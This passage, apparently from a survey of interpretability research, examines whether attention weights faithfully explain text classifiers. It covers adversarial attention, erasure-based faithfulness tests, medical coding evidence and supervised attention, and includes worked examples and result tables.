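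How much this objection helps the case for attention depends on whether a reader takes the heatmap as a plausible explanation or a faithful one. Wiegreffe and Pinter said that the existence of other explanations does not undermine one that is merely plausible. But they thought Jain and Wallace's demand was reasonable for a faithful account of how inputs lead to outputs, because the weights do not reveal that relationship if a model can produce very different weights for the same prediction. They wanted a fairer test of whether a model can do this.

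Wiegreffe and Pinter first trained eight classifiers from different random starting values to measure how much attention weights vary in ordinary training. On SST, the weights changed surprisingly little. For patients without diabetes, they varied a great deal, which makes the very different weights that Jain and Wallace found for those patients less remarkable. Two classifiers trained on the same data may actually rely on different words, so this variation does not make any one heatmap unfaithful, but it does mean that the heatmap describes one trained classifier and not the document.

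They then trained a whole new classifier, the adversary, to imitate the predictions of a normal one while using different weights. For each document, training minimized

$$\text{TVD}(\hat y_a, \hat y_b) - \lambda\,\text{KL}(\alpha_a \parallel \alpha_b)$$

The first term is the distance between the predictions of the adversary $a$ and the normal classifier $b$. The second term rewards distance between their attention weights, and $\lambda$ sets how much that distance counts. Because the adversary had to produce the attention weights for every document with one set of parameters, it was much more constrained than Jain and Wallace's optimizer.

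In all four collections, Wiegreffe and Pinter found an adversary with about the same F1 as the normal classifier and an average JSD above 0.4 from its weights, so on average at least 58% of the weight must have moved to other tokens. With larger values of $\lambda$, the adversary's weights had almost nothing in common with the originals. Compared with the normal classifier, F1 then dropped from 0.902 to 0.885 on IMDb, but from 0.775 to 0.643 on Diabetes, which is below the F1 of the version with equal weights.

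Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that Jain and Wallace had greatly exaggerated how easy the weights are to manipulate, because Jain and Wallace's optimizer could move the weights much further than a trained adversary could for the same change in predictions. In one review with the phrase "brilliant and moving performances by tom and peter finch", the optimizer put all the weight on a single arbitrary word, while the trained adversary kept several words above 0.1. But Wiegreffe and Pinter also confirmed, for some classification tasks, the basic claim that very different weights can give similar predictions, and said that it should give pause to anyone looking for the one true, faithful interpretation in attention weights. The trained adversary is better evidence for that claim than the original edits, because its weights come from an actual trained model.

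### Learned weights as guides for a simpler network

Wiegreffe and Pinter reasoned that if the alternative weights are as good an explanation as the normal ones, they should be equally useful to another model. To test this, they built a simple network that processes each word without context and takes a weighted average of the results, using weights copied from elsewhere. The table gives the network's F1 score with weights from four sources.

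| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anemia | SST | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Normal BiLSTM classifier | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

In every dataset, the simple network did better with the BiLSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself. The difference was only 0.007 on SST but 0.054 on Diabetes. The BiLSTM's attention must therefore favor words that are informative even without their context, which would be unlikely if its weights were arbitrary.

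The simple network performed much worse with the adversary's weights on three collections, and on SST and IMDb it performed worse than with equal weights. Part of the drop on Diabetes might be because the adversary itself was weak, with an F1 of only 0.690. That doesn't explain the drop on IMDb, where the adversary scored 0.905 as a full classifier but the simple network scored only 0.700 with its weights.

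Anemia is the exception, with 0.932 for the adversary's weights and 0.931 for the normal ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter attributed this to the data, in which most patients are in the positive class and their records tend to contain a few telltale words that an adversary can hardly avoid. The adversary's weights also stayed closer to the originals than in the other collections, with an average JSD of 0.58 compared with more than 0.61. Equal weights already gave 0.873, which left little room for a difference.

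These results show that normal attention tends to fall on useful words, but they do not show that the BiLSTM relied on those words for its predictions. The simple network is a different model and can learn to use a word that the BiLSTM ignored. The adversary's weights failed in the simple network, but this does not prove that they misrepresent the adversary. The adversary's encoder trained along with its attention and could have moved information about "brilliant" into the hidden state of a neighboring word. Weight on that neighbor would then help the adversary but not the simple network, which sees only the neighboring word itself at that position.

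### Information in the hidden states

Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, tested whether the hidden states with the most attention are also the ones that contain the most information about the output. They used mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The procedure had four steps:

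1. Rank the hidden states of each test document by attention weight.
2. Collect all the top-ranked states in one group, all the second-ranked states in another, and so on.
3. Sort the states in each group into 50 to 200 clusters, and estimate the mutual information between the cluster and the classifier's output.
4. Compare the order of the groups by attention with their order by mutual information, using a version of Kendall's $\tau$ in which the ranks with more attention count more.

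For a BiLSTM with additive attention, the average $\tau$ was 0.92. Across all encoders, $\tau$ averaged 0.80 for additive attention and only 0.45 for dot-product attention. When the researchers trained a new attention layer on the fixed hidden states of a trained BiLSTM, the correlation stayed as high or rose slightly, so the attention layer can learn to find the informative states by itself. The correlation tended to be low when the weights were nearly equal, which suggests that small differences between weights mean little.

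The 0.92 is not comparable with the 0.37 that Jain and Wallace found on IMDB, because they compared rankings within each document, whereas Wen and colleagues pooled states from the whole test set first. A high pooled value means top-ranked states tend to be informative across the collection, but attention could still rank the states of many individual documents badly. A hidden state can also contain information about the output that the output layer does not use.

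Wen and colleagues also trained adversaries with Wiegreffe and Pinter's method, and the correlation fell by only 0.02 to 0.09. They concluded that attention is robust to this manipulation. On AG News, the adversary's weights had a JSD of 0.66 from the originals, close to the maximum, but the correlation fell by just 0.05. Two classifiers can make nearly the same predictions with almost completely different heatmaps, while attention follows the informative hidden states in both. Each heatmap may describe well what goes into its own model's average. But a reader who sees the words under the shading would get two incompatible accounts of the document, and the study does not show which words the predictions depend on. Wen and colleagues say that their analysis connects the output only to the hidden states, and that a full explanation would have to go back to the input.

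### What an edit leaves unchanged

Others have questioned whether editing weights can explain anything about a model. In *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers* (2025), Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke apply an objection raised by Wiegreffe and Pinter to transformers. They argue that the attention weights and the other parameters were trained together, so changing the weights without retraining puts the model in a state that matches no valid trained solution.

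This is a serious problem when an edit changes the prediction, because the output layer may be reacting to an average vector unlike any it received in training. The change would then be weak evidence of how important the edited position is. Serrano and Smith rescaled the remaining weights, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, since an average of three remaining sentences can also be unusual. The objection is weaker against the claim that very different weights can give the same prediction, because the trained adversaries that support this claim are themselves valid trained solutions.

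Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020), in *Why Attention is Not Explanation*, use an account of causation from the philosophy of science. Under this account, an experiment shows that one thing causes another only if the intervention is "surgical", meaning that it changes the supposed cause and holds the other relevant causes constant. They argue that nobody can change attention weights this way, because the weights are one part of a system whose earlier layers also shape the result. They conclude that attention weights alone cannot provide causal explanations of what a model does.

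That conclusion seems too broad. Jain and Wallace kept every hidden state the same while they changed the weights, and so did Serrano and Smith. Their edits therefore isolate the causal step from the weights to the prediction for a given set of hidden states. If the prediction stays the same after a large edit, it did not depend on those particular weights. But Grimsley and colleagues are right about the relationship that a heatmap suggests, which runs from the words to the prediction. A word affects the prediction through its own hidden state, the hidden states of other words and the attention weights, and editing the weights interrupts only some of these routes.

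In the film review, for example, a BiLSTM could carry the meaning of "waste" into the hidden states of "of" and "time". Setting the attention weight of "waste" to zero might then change nothing, even if deleting the word from the text would turn the prediction positive. Setting the weight of "time" to zero might change the prediction, although "time" by itself is not evidence about the film. Neither edit would show how much the prediction relies on the word "waste".

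In a classifier without an encoder, setting a word's attention weight to zero and rescaling the rest gives the same average as deleting the word and running the classifier again, because each hidden state comes from one word and its attention score does not depend on the others. Both tests therefore measure how much the classifier relies on that word. In Serrano and Smith's classifiers without encoders, attention ranked items about as well as gradients did, or better, although multiplying the two often worked better still. This is the most favorable result for attention in their study. But with one attention layer over all the words, leaving out the recurrent encoder lowered accuracy by 3 to 6 percentage points. For the more accurate classifiers, which have encoders, the weights are a much less reliable guide, and finding out which words a prediction relies on requires changing the words.

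## Removing or isolating the passages

A more direct test is to edit the text and rerun the whole classifier. The encoder then recomputes every hidden state, so deleting the word "waste" also removes any information it had passed to neighboring words. Researchers can remove a passage to see whether the prediction stays the same, or remove everything else to see whether the passage is enough to produce it.

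DeYoung and colleagues defined a score for each of these edits as part of the ERASER benchmark. Take the label that the model predicts from the full text $x$, and let $p(x)$ be the probability it gives that label. For a passage $r$,

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(r)$$

where $x \setminus r$ is the text without the passage. High comprehensiveness means that the model loses confidence when the passage goes. For sufficiency, lower is better, because a score near 0 means that the passage alone gives almost the same probability as the full text. Both scores can be negative, if an edit makes the model more confident.

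Sufficiency resembles the oracle test on the trial reports, but it uses a model trained on full texts, whereas Lehman and colleagues trained the oracle test's classifier on the marked passages. Kamp and colleagues tested whether sufficiency predicts how much a classifier gains from training on marked passages.

### A duplicate can hide a passage that the model uses

Suppose a classifier reads hospital notes and estimates the probability that the patient has asthma. Its score starts at −2, each mention of asthma adds 4, and a logistic curve turns the score into a probability.

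| Mentions left in the text | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 0.998 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.881 |
| 0 | −2 | 0.119 |

If a note mentions asthma only once, removing that mention lowers the probability from 0.881 to 0.119, a comprehensiveness of 0.762. If the medication list mentions asthma again, removing the first mention lowers the probability only from 0.998 to 0.881, a comprehensiveness of 0.117. With a third mention, the comprehensiveness of the first would be 0.002. The first mention adds 4 to the score in every case, but the more often the note repeats the diagnosis, the less the model seems to depend on any one mention.

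Measuring sufficiency helps detect this. In the note with two mentions, keeping only the first also gives a probability of 0.881, so that mention is nearly sufficient by itself even though removing it alone has little effect. Removing both mentions lowers the probability by 0.878, which shows how much the classifier depends on them together. Low comprehensiveness for one passage is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores it, unless the test also removes the other passages with the same content.

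A good sufficiency score can be misleading too. If a model gives a label a high probability for almost any input, almost any passage will appear sufficient, so researchers need to compare both scores with those for other passages of the same length.

### Attention against gradients, LIME and chance

DeYoung and colleagues used the same classifiers to compare four rankings of tokens: by attention, by gradients, by LIME and at random. The classifiers put a recurrent network and additive attention on top of BERT, or on top of simple word vectors for the two collections with the longest documents. For each ranking, the researchers removed the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens and averaged the drops. The table gives this average as comprehensiveness.

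| Collection | Attention | Gradients | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial reports | −0.002 | 0.046 | 0.006 | −0.001 |
| BoolQ | 0.010 | 0.024 | 0.028 | 0.000 |
| Movie Reviews | 0.129 | 0.142 | 0.187 | 0.058 |
| FEVER | 0.037 | 0.059 | 0.212 | 0.034 |
| MultiRC | 0.036 | 0.077 | 0.213 | 0.029 |
| CoS-E | 0.080 | 0.124 | 0.223 | 0.072 |
| e-SNLI | 0.105 | 0.180 | 0.437 | 0.081 |

Gradients and LIME did better than attention in all seven collections. Attention did better than random choice in six, but by 0.024 or less in five of those. In the sixth, film reviews, keeping only the most attended words gave a sufficiency score of 0.097 (lower is better), about as good as LIME's 0.093 and far better than the 0.330 for random words. On e-SNLI, the most attended words were less sufficient than random ones, at 0.583 compared with 0.487.

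LIME has an advantage in this comparison because it fits its scores to the model's outputs on texts with some words missing, which is close to what the test measures. Gradients did better than attention even without this advantage.

DeYoung and colleagues concluded that attention agrees better with people than the other methods do but is less faithful. The evidence for better agreement comes mostly from the trial reports and BoolQ, where nearly tied weights probably inflated attention's AUPRC. The removal scores on the trial reports are consistent with this, since attention scored about the same as random choice, as it would if ties left the order of removal arbitrary. In the other five collections, attention's AUPRC was at most 0.032 above that of gradients, and on e-SNLI it was lower.

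### Medical coding: overlap and removal on the same models

Hospitals assign each patient's stay standard codes for diagnoses and procedures, mainly for billing and statistics. Models that suggest these codes usually compute separate attention weights for each code, so one note can have one heatmap for asthma and another for endocarditis. Removing the passage highlighted for a code can then show whether the model's prediction of that code depends on it.

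The marked evidence comes from *MDACE* (Cheng, Jafari and colleagues, 2023). Professional coders marked the text that supported each code in 302 hospital charts, and other coders did the same for 52 charts of doctors' fees. Hospital coders normally stop once they have enough support for a code, so the researchers asked them only for sufficient evidence, and they marked about 1.2 passages per code. The researchers asked the fee coders to mark all the evidence, and they marked about 3.4. The two groups followed different coding rules and used different notes, but judging by these counts, many codes seem to have support in several places, as in the asthma example.

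Models often attend to one of these other places. Cheng, Jafari and colleagues selected words by their attention weights in a convolutional classifier, and these words matched the marked ones with an F1 of 36.2 out of 100. When they also counted the same words elsewhere in the chart, F1 rose to 47.7. Some of that increase is spurious, since "hr" can mean "hour" in one place and "heart rate" in another.

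The coders confirmed only 45% of the hospital's original codes for these charts. Models learn from the original codes but have to find evidence for the coders' new ones. Cheng, Jafari and colleagues scored the evidence for every code the coders marked, whether or not the model predicted it. Attention for a code that the model rejects does not explain a prediction, so low overlap for rejected codes is weak evidence about whether the heatmaps for predicted codes are faithful.

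Edin, Borgholt and colleagues (2024), in *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records*, measured both overlap and faithfulness on the same coding models. They trained a transformer with ten different random starting values and tested it on 61 marked notes. Besides attention and several gradient methods, they tried a combination called AttInGrad, which scores token $t$ for code $j$ as

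$$\alpha_{jt}\,\left\lVert x_t \odot \frac{\partial f_j}{\partial x_t} \right\rVert_2$$

This method multiplies the token's input vector by its gradient, component by component, then multiplies the attention weight by the length of the resulting vector. The table shows F1 scores, out of 100, for overlap with the marked evidence.

| Token score | Standard model | Model with supervised attention |
|---|---|---|
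| Attention | 36.6 | 42.2 |
| Input times gradient | 31.6 | 32.0 |
| AttInGrad | 41.5 | 43.0 |

AttInGrad also did better than attention on comprehensiveness and sufficiency. It had better comprehensiveness than the gradient methods but slightly worse sufficiency. So in these models, adding gradients to attention made it more plausible and more faithful.

Supervised attention raised the overlap for attention weights by 5.6 points but barely changed the overlap for gradient scores. Edin and colleagues suspect that this training mostly corrected the attention weights and did little to change which words the model used.

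Much of attention's poor performance came from punctuation and other tokens without letters or digits. These made up 32.2% of all tokens but only 5.8% of those in the marked evidence. Across the ten training runs, attention's comprehensiveness was lower when more of these tokens were in its top five, with a correlation stronger than −0.8. Setting their scores to zero raised attention's overlap from 36.5 to 40.2. Edin and colleagues suggest that the encoder stores information about the surrounding words in such tokens, and that nothing in training determines which ones it uses.

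A large weight on a comma can correctly show which hidden state matters, as with the full stop that summarizes its sentence. But deleting the comma from the text leaves the diagnosis in place, and the encoder can store the same information in another token. The probability then hardly changes, and the removal test correctly shows that the comma was not the evidence.

Edin and colleagues also proposed a way to match supervised attention without marked evidence by combining AttInGrad with a form of training that hides most of the text. Its overlap was 41.9, compared with 42.2 for supervised attention, and its sufficiency score was half that of supervised attention. But *The Anatomy of Evidence* (2025) points out that the method still needs some marked evidence to set the cutoff between selected and unselected tokens. It also found that supervised attention produced more exact matches with the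 marked passages.

### When a few tokens are nearly enough

Li, Schlegel and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales*, ran newer removal tests on three coding models, CAML, LAAT and the transformer PLM-ICD. They measured the percentage drop in precision among each model's top-ranked codes. When PLM-ICD received only the 200 tokens it had attended to most, which made up 11% to 16% of the text, precision fell by 10% for the 50 most common codes and by 25% for the full set.

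When the researchers removed the most attended tokens instead, PLM-ICD lost less precision than LAAT. It also lost less than CAML, a simple convolutional model, on the older of their two collections. They think that pretraining on medical text helps PLM-ICD extract the necessary information from the remaining words. Duplicate evidence produces this pattern of good sufficiency and modest comprehensiveness.

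Many other selections of 200 tokens might also do well. In *Less is More*, Douglas, Gan and colleagues filtered hospital notes down to clinically important terms before training a coding model. The model used only 22% of the content but performed almost as well as one given the full notes. Attention could therefore pass the sufficiency test just by favoring clinical terms, even if the terms it highlighted for one code often belonged to another.

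The most attended tokens were close to sufficient for the model, but they overlapped very little with what annotators marked. In a new set of 150 notes, PLM-ICD's top 200 tokens had an F1 of 4.3 out of 100, compared with 30.1 for passages picked out by the language model Gemini 2 Flash. The low score is probably partly due to the size of the selection, since the annotators marked about 13 tokens per code, and a selection of 200 tokens that included all 13 would have an F1 of only 12. But with 50 tokens and only the common codes, PLM-ICD's F1 was still only 9.5.

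### Five tokens against a random window

Cheng, Liesaputra and Trotman (2026), in *CoLa-ICD*, used a simpler removal test. Their coding model represents each code by several terms, including synonyms and abbreviations, and each term acts as a query for its own attention head. For each code, they deleted the five-token window with the most attention and measured how far the code's probability fell. As a control, they deleted a random window of the same length.

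| Codes | Most attended window | Random window | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.097 | 0.023 | 0.074 |
| Rare (1 to 10 training examples) | 0.113 | 0.037 | 0.076 |

The attended window clearly matters more than a random one. Cheng, Liesaputra and Trotman also say the effect is stronger for rare codes and infer that these predictions rely on evidence specific to the code. The larger drop of 0.113 seems to support this, but random deletions also hurt rare codes more. The difference between the drops from attended and random deletions is almost the same in both rows, and their ratio is lower for rare codes, about 3 compared with 4.

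A random window is an easy control to beat. In a note of 2,000 tokens, a five-token window can start in 1,996 places, and only six would overlap a given two-token passage such as "bacterial endocarditis". The window therefore misses that passage 99.7% of the time. A program that highlighted any diagnosis in the note, including the wrong one, might well beat this control.

The drop of 0.023 for random windows is also too large for missing evidence alone to explain. Even if a code had three or four short supporting passages, and deleting part of any one took its probability from 1 to 0, random deletions would lower the average by only about 0.01. Weaker clues elsewhere in the note may account for some of the rest, but the deletion itself may also disturb the model. CoLa-ICD splits each note into segments before encoding them, so deleting five tokens can move words across every later boundary.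 The random window is a weak baseline, but it is useful for measuring this disturbance.

A stronger test would add at least one of these controls:

- The marked passage. The MDACE charts come from one of the two collections that CoLa-ICD uses. If deleting the marked words lowered the probability much more than deleting the attended window, attention would have missed text that the model relies on.
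- The five-token window with the largest gradients. This would show whether attention finds influential text any better than another score from the same model.
- The window with the most attention for a different code in the same note. It probably contains clinical terms too, so it would show whether attention finds evidence for a particular code or just medically important text.

Recording the probabilities of all the other codes after each deletion would also help. Removing "bacterial endocarditis" should lower the probability of the endocarditis code and leave that of the asthma code roughly unchanged. If both fell, the deletion would have disrupted the model in general.

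The average drop of 0.097 could come from one code in ten losing nearly all its probability or from every code losing a little. Counting how many codes fell below the prediction threshold would distinguish these cases.

Cheng, Liesaputra and Trotman also retrained the model without some of its components, and the difference between the two windows shrank from 0.074 to between 0.027 and 0.048. They take this as a sign that the components help attention select more useful text. But the variants are different models, and one that relies on several mentions would lose less from any single deletion even if its attention were equally accurate. Edin and colleagues likewise warn that average drops like those used in ERASER are unsuitable for comparing different models. It is safer to compare several ways of choosing words within one model.

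### Edited text is unlike the training data

The main objection to all these tests is that the edits produce text unlike the model's training data. The probability may then drop because the input is unusual rather than because the model has lost its evidence. Deletion can also reverse the meaning of the remaining text. If "no" has the most attention in "no evidence of pneumonia", deleting it leaves "evidence of pneumonia".

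Keeping only a few words usually changes the text more than removing them does. On ERASER's trial reports, the classifier was more confident when given only the tokens with the largest gradients than when given the full article, with a sufficiency of −0.138. Scattered words are very unlikely to be a better basis for judging a trial than the whole report, so the classifier's confidence on such input is a poor measure of how much evidence the words contain.

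In *Learning to Explain*, Mihaila (2026) raises this objection and the problem of redundancy, and prefers to judge explanations by their agreement with people. He trained a small network to use a BERT classifier's attention patterns to predict which words people would mark. For each token, the network receives 24 attention weights, one in each direction between that token and the classification token for each of the 12 heads in the last layer. He trained it on two tasks at a time and tested it on a third. The table gives its F1 for overlap with the words people marked.

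| Method | Film-review sentiment | Grammatical errors | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0.398 | 0.468 | 0.473 |
| Average last-layer attention | 0.327 | 0.353 | 0.362 |
| Random marking | 0.258 | 0.387 | 0.293 |

The network had the highest F1 in all three tasks. On grammatical errors, it led the best of the twelve established methods by 31%, but this overstates its success because random marking also did better than all twelve. The network's lead over random marking was 21%.

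The study shows that attention patterns contain information about which words people will mark, even in a task the network wasn't trained on. It doesn't show which words BERT relies on, because Mihaila never removed any. BERT's parameters stayed fixed, so the network changed the heatmap without changing how BERT reaches its predictions. The flaws of removal tests are therefore a reason to improve them.

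One option is to retrain the model on edited text, so that the edits are no longer unfamiliar. DeYoung and colleagues mention a test of this kind, ROAR, which trains a new model for each fraction of the input removed. But a new model can learn to use clues that the old one did not use. In Metzner and colleagues' experiments on pathology reports, for example, retraining without the highlighted text did not reduce accuracy, but the model trained on full reports may still have relied on that text.

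Another approach is to hide words during training, so that the model has already processed text with gaps before the test. Edin and colleagues did this, although their aim was to make the model ignore irrelevant words. They made two copies of a trained coding model and kept one fixed. For each batch of notes, they searched for the smallest set of tokens that let the second copy give nearly the same output, and replaced the rest, about 90% of the text, with placeholders. They then trained the second copy to match the fixed one on full notes and to give the same output with and without the placeholders. A removal test that uses the same placeholders should disturb such a model less. The results apply only to the retrained model, though, and training it to give the same output from a tenth of the text may change which words it relies on.

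The remaining option is to replace the passage with other natural text, which requires no retraining. Li's test on the trial reports similarly swapped the treatment and the comparator in the prompt, which left every sentence readable. In a hospital note, a researcher could change "history of asthma" to "history of gout". If the model relies on the passage, the probability of the asthma code should fall and that of the gout code should rise, which would be hard to explain as a general reaction to strange text. However, the replacement has to fit the rest of the note. If the medication list still includes an asthma inhaler, the asthma code's probability may stay high even in a model that used the original phrase.

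## Training attention on marked evidence

Removal and overlap tests can show that a finished model's attention misses the evidence, but they do nothing to correct it. Supervised attention tries to correct it during training, by penalizing weights that differ from the human marking. Lehman and colleagues did this in a separate first stage, attention pretraining, after which attention was free to drift. Most later work trains for the label and the marking together:

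$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{match}}$$

The task loss penalizes wrong labels, the matching loss penalizes attention that differs from the marking, and $\lambda$ sets how much the matching loss counts. Training uses the marking, but at test time the model receives only the text.

### From marked words to a matching loss

Attention weights sum to 1, but a human marking is a list of yes-or-no decisions. The usual solution is to divide the marking by its total. If $y_t$ is 1 for an evidence token and 0 for any other token, the target is

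$$d_t = \frac{y_t}{\sum_k y_k}$$

so with $m$ evidence tokens, each has a target of $1/m$. Texts without marked words need a separate rule. Zhong, Shao and McKeown, in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, give every word of such a text the same target. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) applies the matching loss only to posts labeled offensive or hateful.

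Suppose an annotator marks "painfully slow" in "The service was painfully slow." The sentence has six tokens, counting the full stop, and the two marked tokens each have a target of 0.5. A classifier gives the six tokens weights of 0.05, 0.30, 0.05, 0.10, 0.40 and 0.10, so the attention mass on the evidence is 0.5. The table gives five matching losses for these weights, and for equal weights in both this sentence and the earlier illustrative document of 4,200 tokens with 50 evidence tokens.

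| Loss | Formula | Example weights | Equal weights, 6 tokens | Equal weights, 4,200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_t (\alpha_t - d_t)^2$ | 0.046 | 0.056 | 0.0000047 |
| Absolute | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_t \lvert \alpha_t - d_t \rvert$ | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.00047 |
| KL | $\sum_t d_t \log (d_t/\alpha_t)$ | 0.92 | 1.10 | 4.43 |
| Order | $\sum_{t \in E} \min\left(\frac{\alpha_t}{\max_{j \notin E} \alpha_j} - 1,\, 0\right)^2$ | 0.44 | 0 | 0 |
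| Mass | $-\log \sum_{t \in E} \alpha_t$ | 0.69 | 1.10 | 4.43 |

Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *ER-Test*, compared the first four, with slightly different scaling. They recommend the order loss for noisy markings because it only requires every marked token to rank at least as high as every unmarked token. In the example, "slow" already outranks "service", so the whole penalty comes from "painfully".

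The mass loss ignores how the weight is divided within the evidence. The KL loss adds a penalty for dividing it unevenly:

$$\text{KL} = -\log(\text{mass}) + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{t \in E} \log\frac{1/m}{\alpha_t/\text{mass}}$$

In the example, the two terms are 0.69 and 0.22. The second comes from giving "slow" four times the weight of "painfully". A model that can recognize the complaint from "slow" alone would still receive this penalty.

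In the long document, each evidence token has a target of 0.02, and the squared loss is averaged across about 700 times as many tokens. When all attention weights are equal, this loss is about 12,000 times smaller than in the short sentence, so the same $\lambda$ would give the marking almost no influence. Summing the squares instead of averaging them reduces the factor to 17. The KL loss, in contrast, is four times larger in the long document. Researchers therefore have to retune $\lambda$ when the loss or text length changes. Zhong and colleagues used 0.3 with the KL loss on single sentences, while other studies have searched from 0.01 to 100.

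Some papers use a loss that compares the weights directly with the 0s and 1s. A softmax cannot give two tokens a weight of 1 each, so this loss never reaches zero when more than one token is marked. Nguyen, Mallart and colleagues, in *Regularization, Semi-supervision, and Supervision for a Plausible Attention-Based Explanation*, found that training the softmax weights directly did not work in their models. They instead converted the scores that enter the softmax into independent values between 0 and 1, and trained those values to overlap with the marking.

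### Learning which marked words deserve attention

Bao, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales*, doubted that a marking is a good target even after this conversion. People mark whole phrases, differ in how much they mark, and don't know which words a particular network can use. So they trained a second network to translate markings into useful attention:

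1. Train attention classifiers on tens of thousands of labeled beer reviews, and have another program mark the important words in them.
2. Train the second network to predict the classifiers' attention from the text and the automatic marks. An additional loss makes the representations of beer and hotel reviews hard to tell apart, so that the mapping also works on hotels.
3. Give this network 200 hotel reviews with human marking, for which it produces attention targets.
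4. Train a hotel classifier on the 200 labels and these targets, using the cosine distance between target and attention as the matching loss.

They also tested the method within beer reviews, learning the mapping from two aspects of a beer and applying it to a third. The table gives the percent accuracy of classifiers trained on 200 labeled reviews. In the last column, the targets come from a classifier trained on a large labeled set for the same task.

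| Task | No marking | Marking as target | Learned mapping | Attention from a large labeled set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer: look | 72.8 | 76.4 | 79.5 | 80.3 |
| Beer: aroma | 69.9 | 76.5 | 77.9 | 78.1 |
| Beer: palate | 74.7 | 73.4 | 75.2 | 75.5 |
| Hotel: location | 80.4 | 82.1 | 84.5 | 85.4 |
| Hotel: cleanliness | 87.0 | 87.2 | 90.7 | 92.1 |
| Hotel: service | 87.4 | 86.4 | 89.9 | 92.4 |

Training attention directly on the human markings lowered accuracy in two of the six tasks, while using the learned mapping raised it in all six. In a review where someone had marked a whole passage about clean rooms, the mapping concentrated on "clean", "cleanest", "rooms" and "bathroom". On the hotel reviews, the mapping's targets were about half as far from the attention in the last column as the raw markings were.

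A classifier trained without marking needed 800 labeled reviews for location, 3,100 for cleanliness and 1,900 for service to match the mapping's accuracy. Marking roughly doubles the cost of annotating a review, so 200 marked reviews would cost about as much as 400 unmarked ones. However, the method also used the labeled beer reviews, so the marking may not account for all of the savings.

### How many words a reader has to check

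Zhong and colleagues worked on sentences in which one party has a view of another or affects it. The model receives the source and the target and classifies the relation between them. The GFBF dataset labels whether the source is good or bad for the target, and MPQA labels attitudes as positive, negative or neutral. Training attention with the KL loss raised accuracy from 80.4% to 88.7% on GFBF and from 62.4% to 68.7% on MPQA. A model that predicted the marked words as a separate output reached only 85.1% and 63.0%.

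Supervised attention helped even when few examples were marked. In a harder version of the task, where the model also had to detect whether there was any relation, it raised F1 by about 5 points, and 100 marked examples were enough for about half of that gain. A model trained on only 200 examples, all marked, did worse than one trained on all the examples with just 50 or 100 marked.

They also proposed two measures of how well attention leads a reader to a particular word. Probes-needed is the number of words the reader checks, in descending order of attention weight, before reaching it. Mass-needed is the total attention weight of the words ranked above it. They applied both measures to the marked word and to the most influential word, the one that lowers the model's confidence most when a placeholder replaces it. The table gives the results on GFBF, where the figures for influential words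 cover only correct predictions.

| Attention training | Probes, marked word | Mass, marked word | Probes, influential word | Mass, influential word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 8.00 | 0.80 | 8.46 | 0.78 |
| 100 markings | 1.73 | 0.13 | 2.06 | 0.12 |
| All markings | 1.55 | 0.11 | 2.02 | 0.10 |

A random ranking would have a mass-needed of about 0.5. Ordinary attention did worse, so it systematically put weight outside the marked evidence. In "Socialized medicine will hurt Medicare", it emphasized the target, "Medicare", instead of "hurt".

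On MPQA, crowd workers preferred supervised attention in 34.7% of comparisons and ordinary attention in 18.0%, with the rest tied. But supervised attention did not show more accurately which words influenced the model. A reader following its weights would still need 17 probes to find the most influential word, and the mass-needed was 0.69, again worse than random. Zhong and colleagues suspect the markings are the cause, since they average more than four words on MPQA and fewer than two on GFBF. A marking such as "dissatisfaction over" sets the same target for "over" as for "dissatisfaction", the word that expresses the attitude.

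Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019) also used human judges in *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?* They compared two film-review classifiers that weighted whole sentences. The unsupervised one learned its weights from the review labels alone, and the supervised one used each sentence's estimated probability of being marked as evidence. For each of 166 reviews that both classified correctly, judges saw the predicted label and the three sentences each classifier weighted most. They preferred the supervised classifier's sentences for 43% of reviews and the unsupervised classifier's for 20%, and rated the rest equal. The unsupervised classifier more often picked descriptions of the plot, but judges still preferred its sentences to random ones by 57% to 16%.

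The supervised classifier was 90.0% accurate and the unsupervised one 88.5%, a difference of three reviews in a test set of 200. Strout and colleagues also noticed that when both classifiers got a review wrong, the supervised one tended to highlight sentences that supported the wrong label, while the unsupervised one more often highlighted sentences that supported the right one. They had too few such reviews to be sure. If the pattern is real, supervised highlights would make errors harder to notice.

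### Half a million marked sentence pairs

Stacey, Belinkov and Rei (2021), in *Supervising Model Attention with Human Explanations for Robust Natural Language Inference*, applied the method to BERT with about 550,000 training pairs from e-SNLI. They supervised the classification token's attention in the final layer, which worked better than supervising earlier layers, and their loss summed the squared differences between the attention weights and the target weights. To choose heads, they supervised each of the 12 alone, ranked them by the resulting accuracy, and then supervised the top 1, 3, 6, 9 or 12 together. Supervising three heads worked best, perhaps because the other nine could keep their own functions. The choice of heads and layers may matter less in other settings. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, results hardly differed among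 heads or among layers 6 to 11.

The table gives BERT's accuracy in percent, averaged over 25 runs.

| Test data | Ordinary BERT | Supervised attention | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 89.77 | 90.17 | +0.40 |
| SNLI-hard: items that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong | 79.36 | 80.15 | +0.79 |
| MultiNLI, matched: pairs from other kinds of text | 72.28 | 73.19 | +0.91 |
| MultiNLI, mismatched: further kinds of text | 72.52 | 73.36 | +0.84 |
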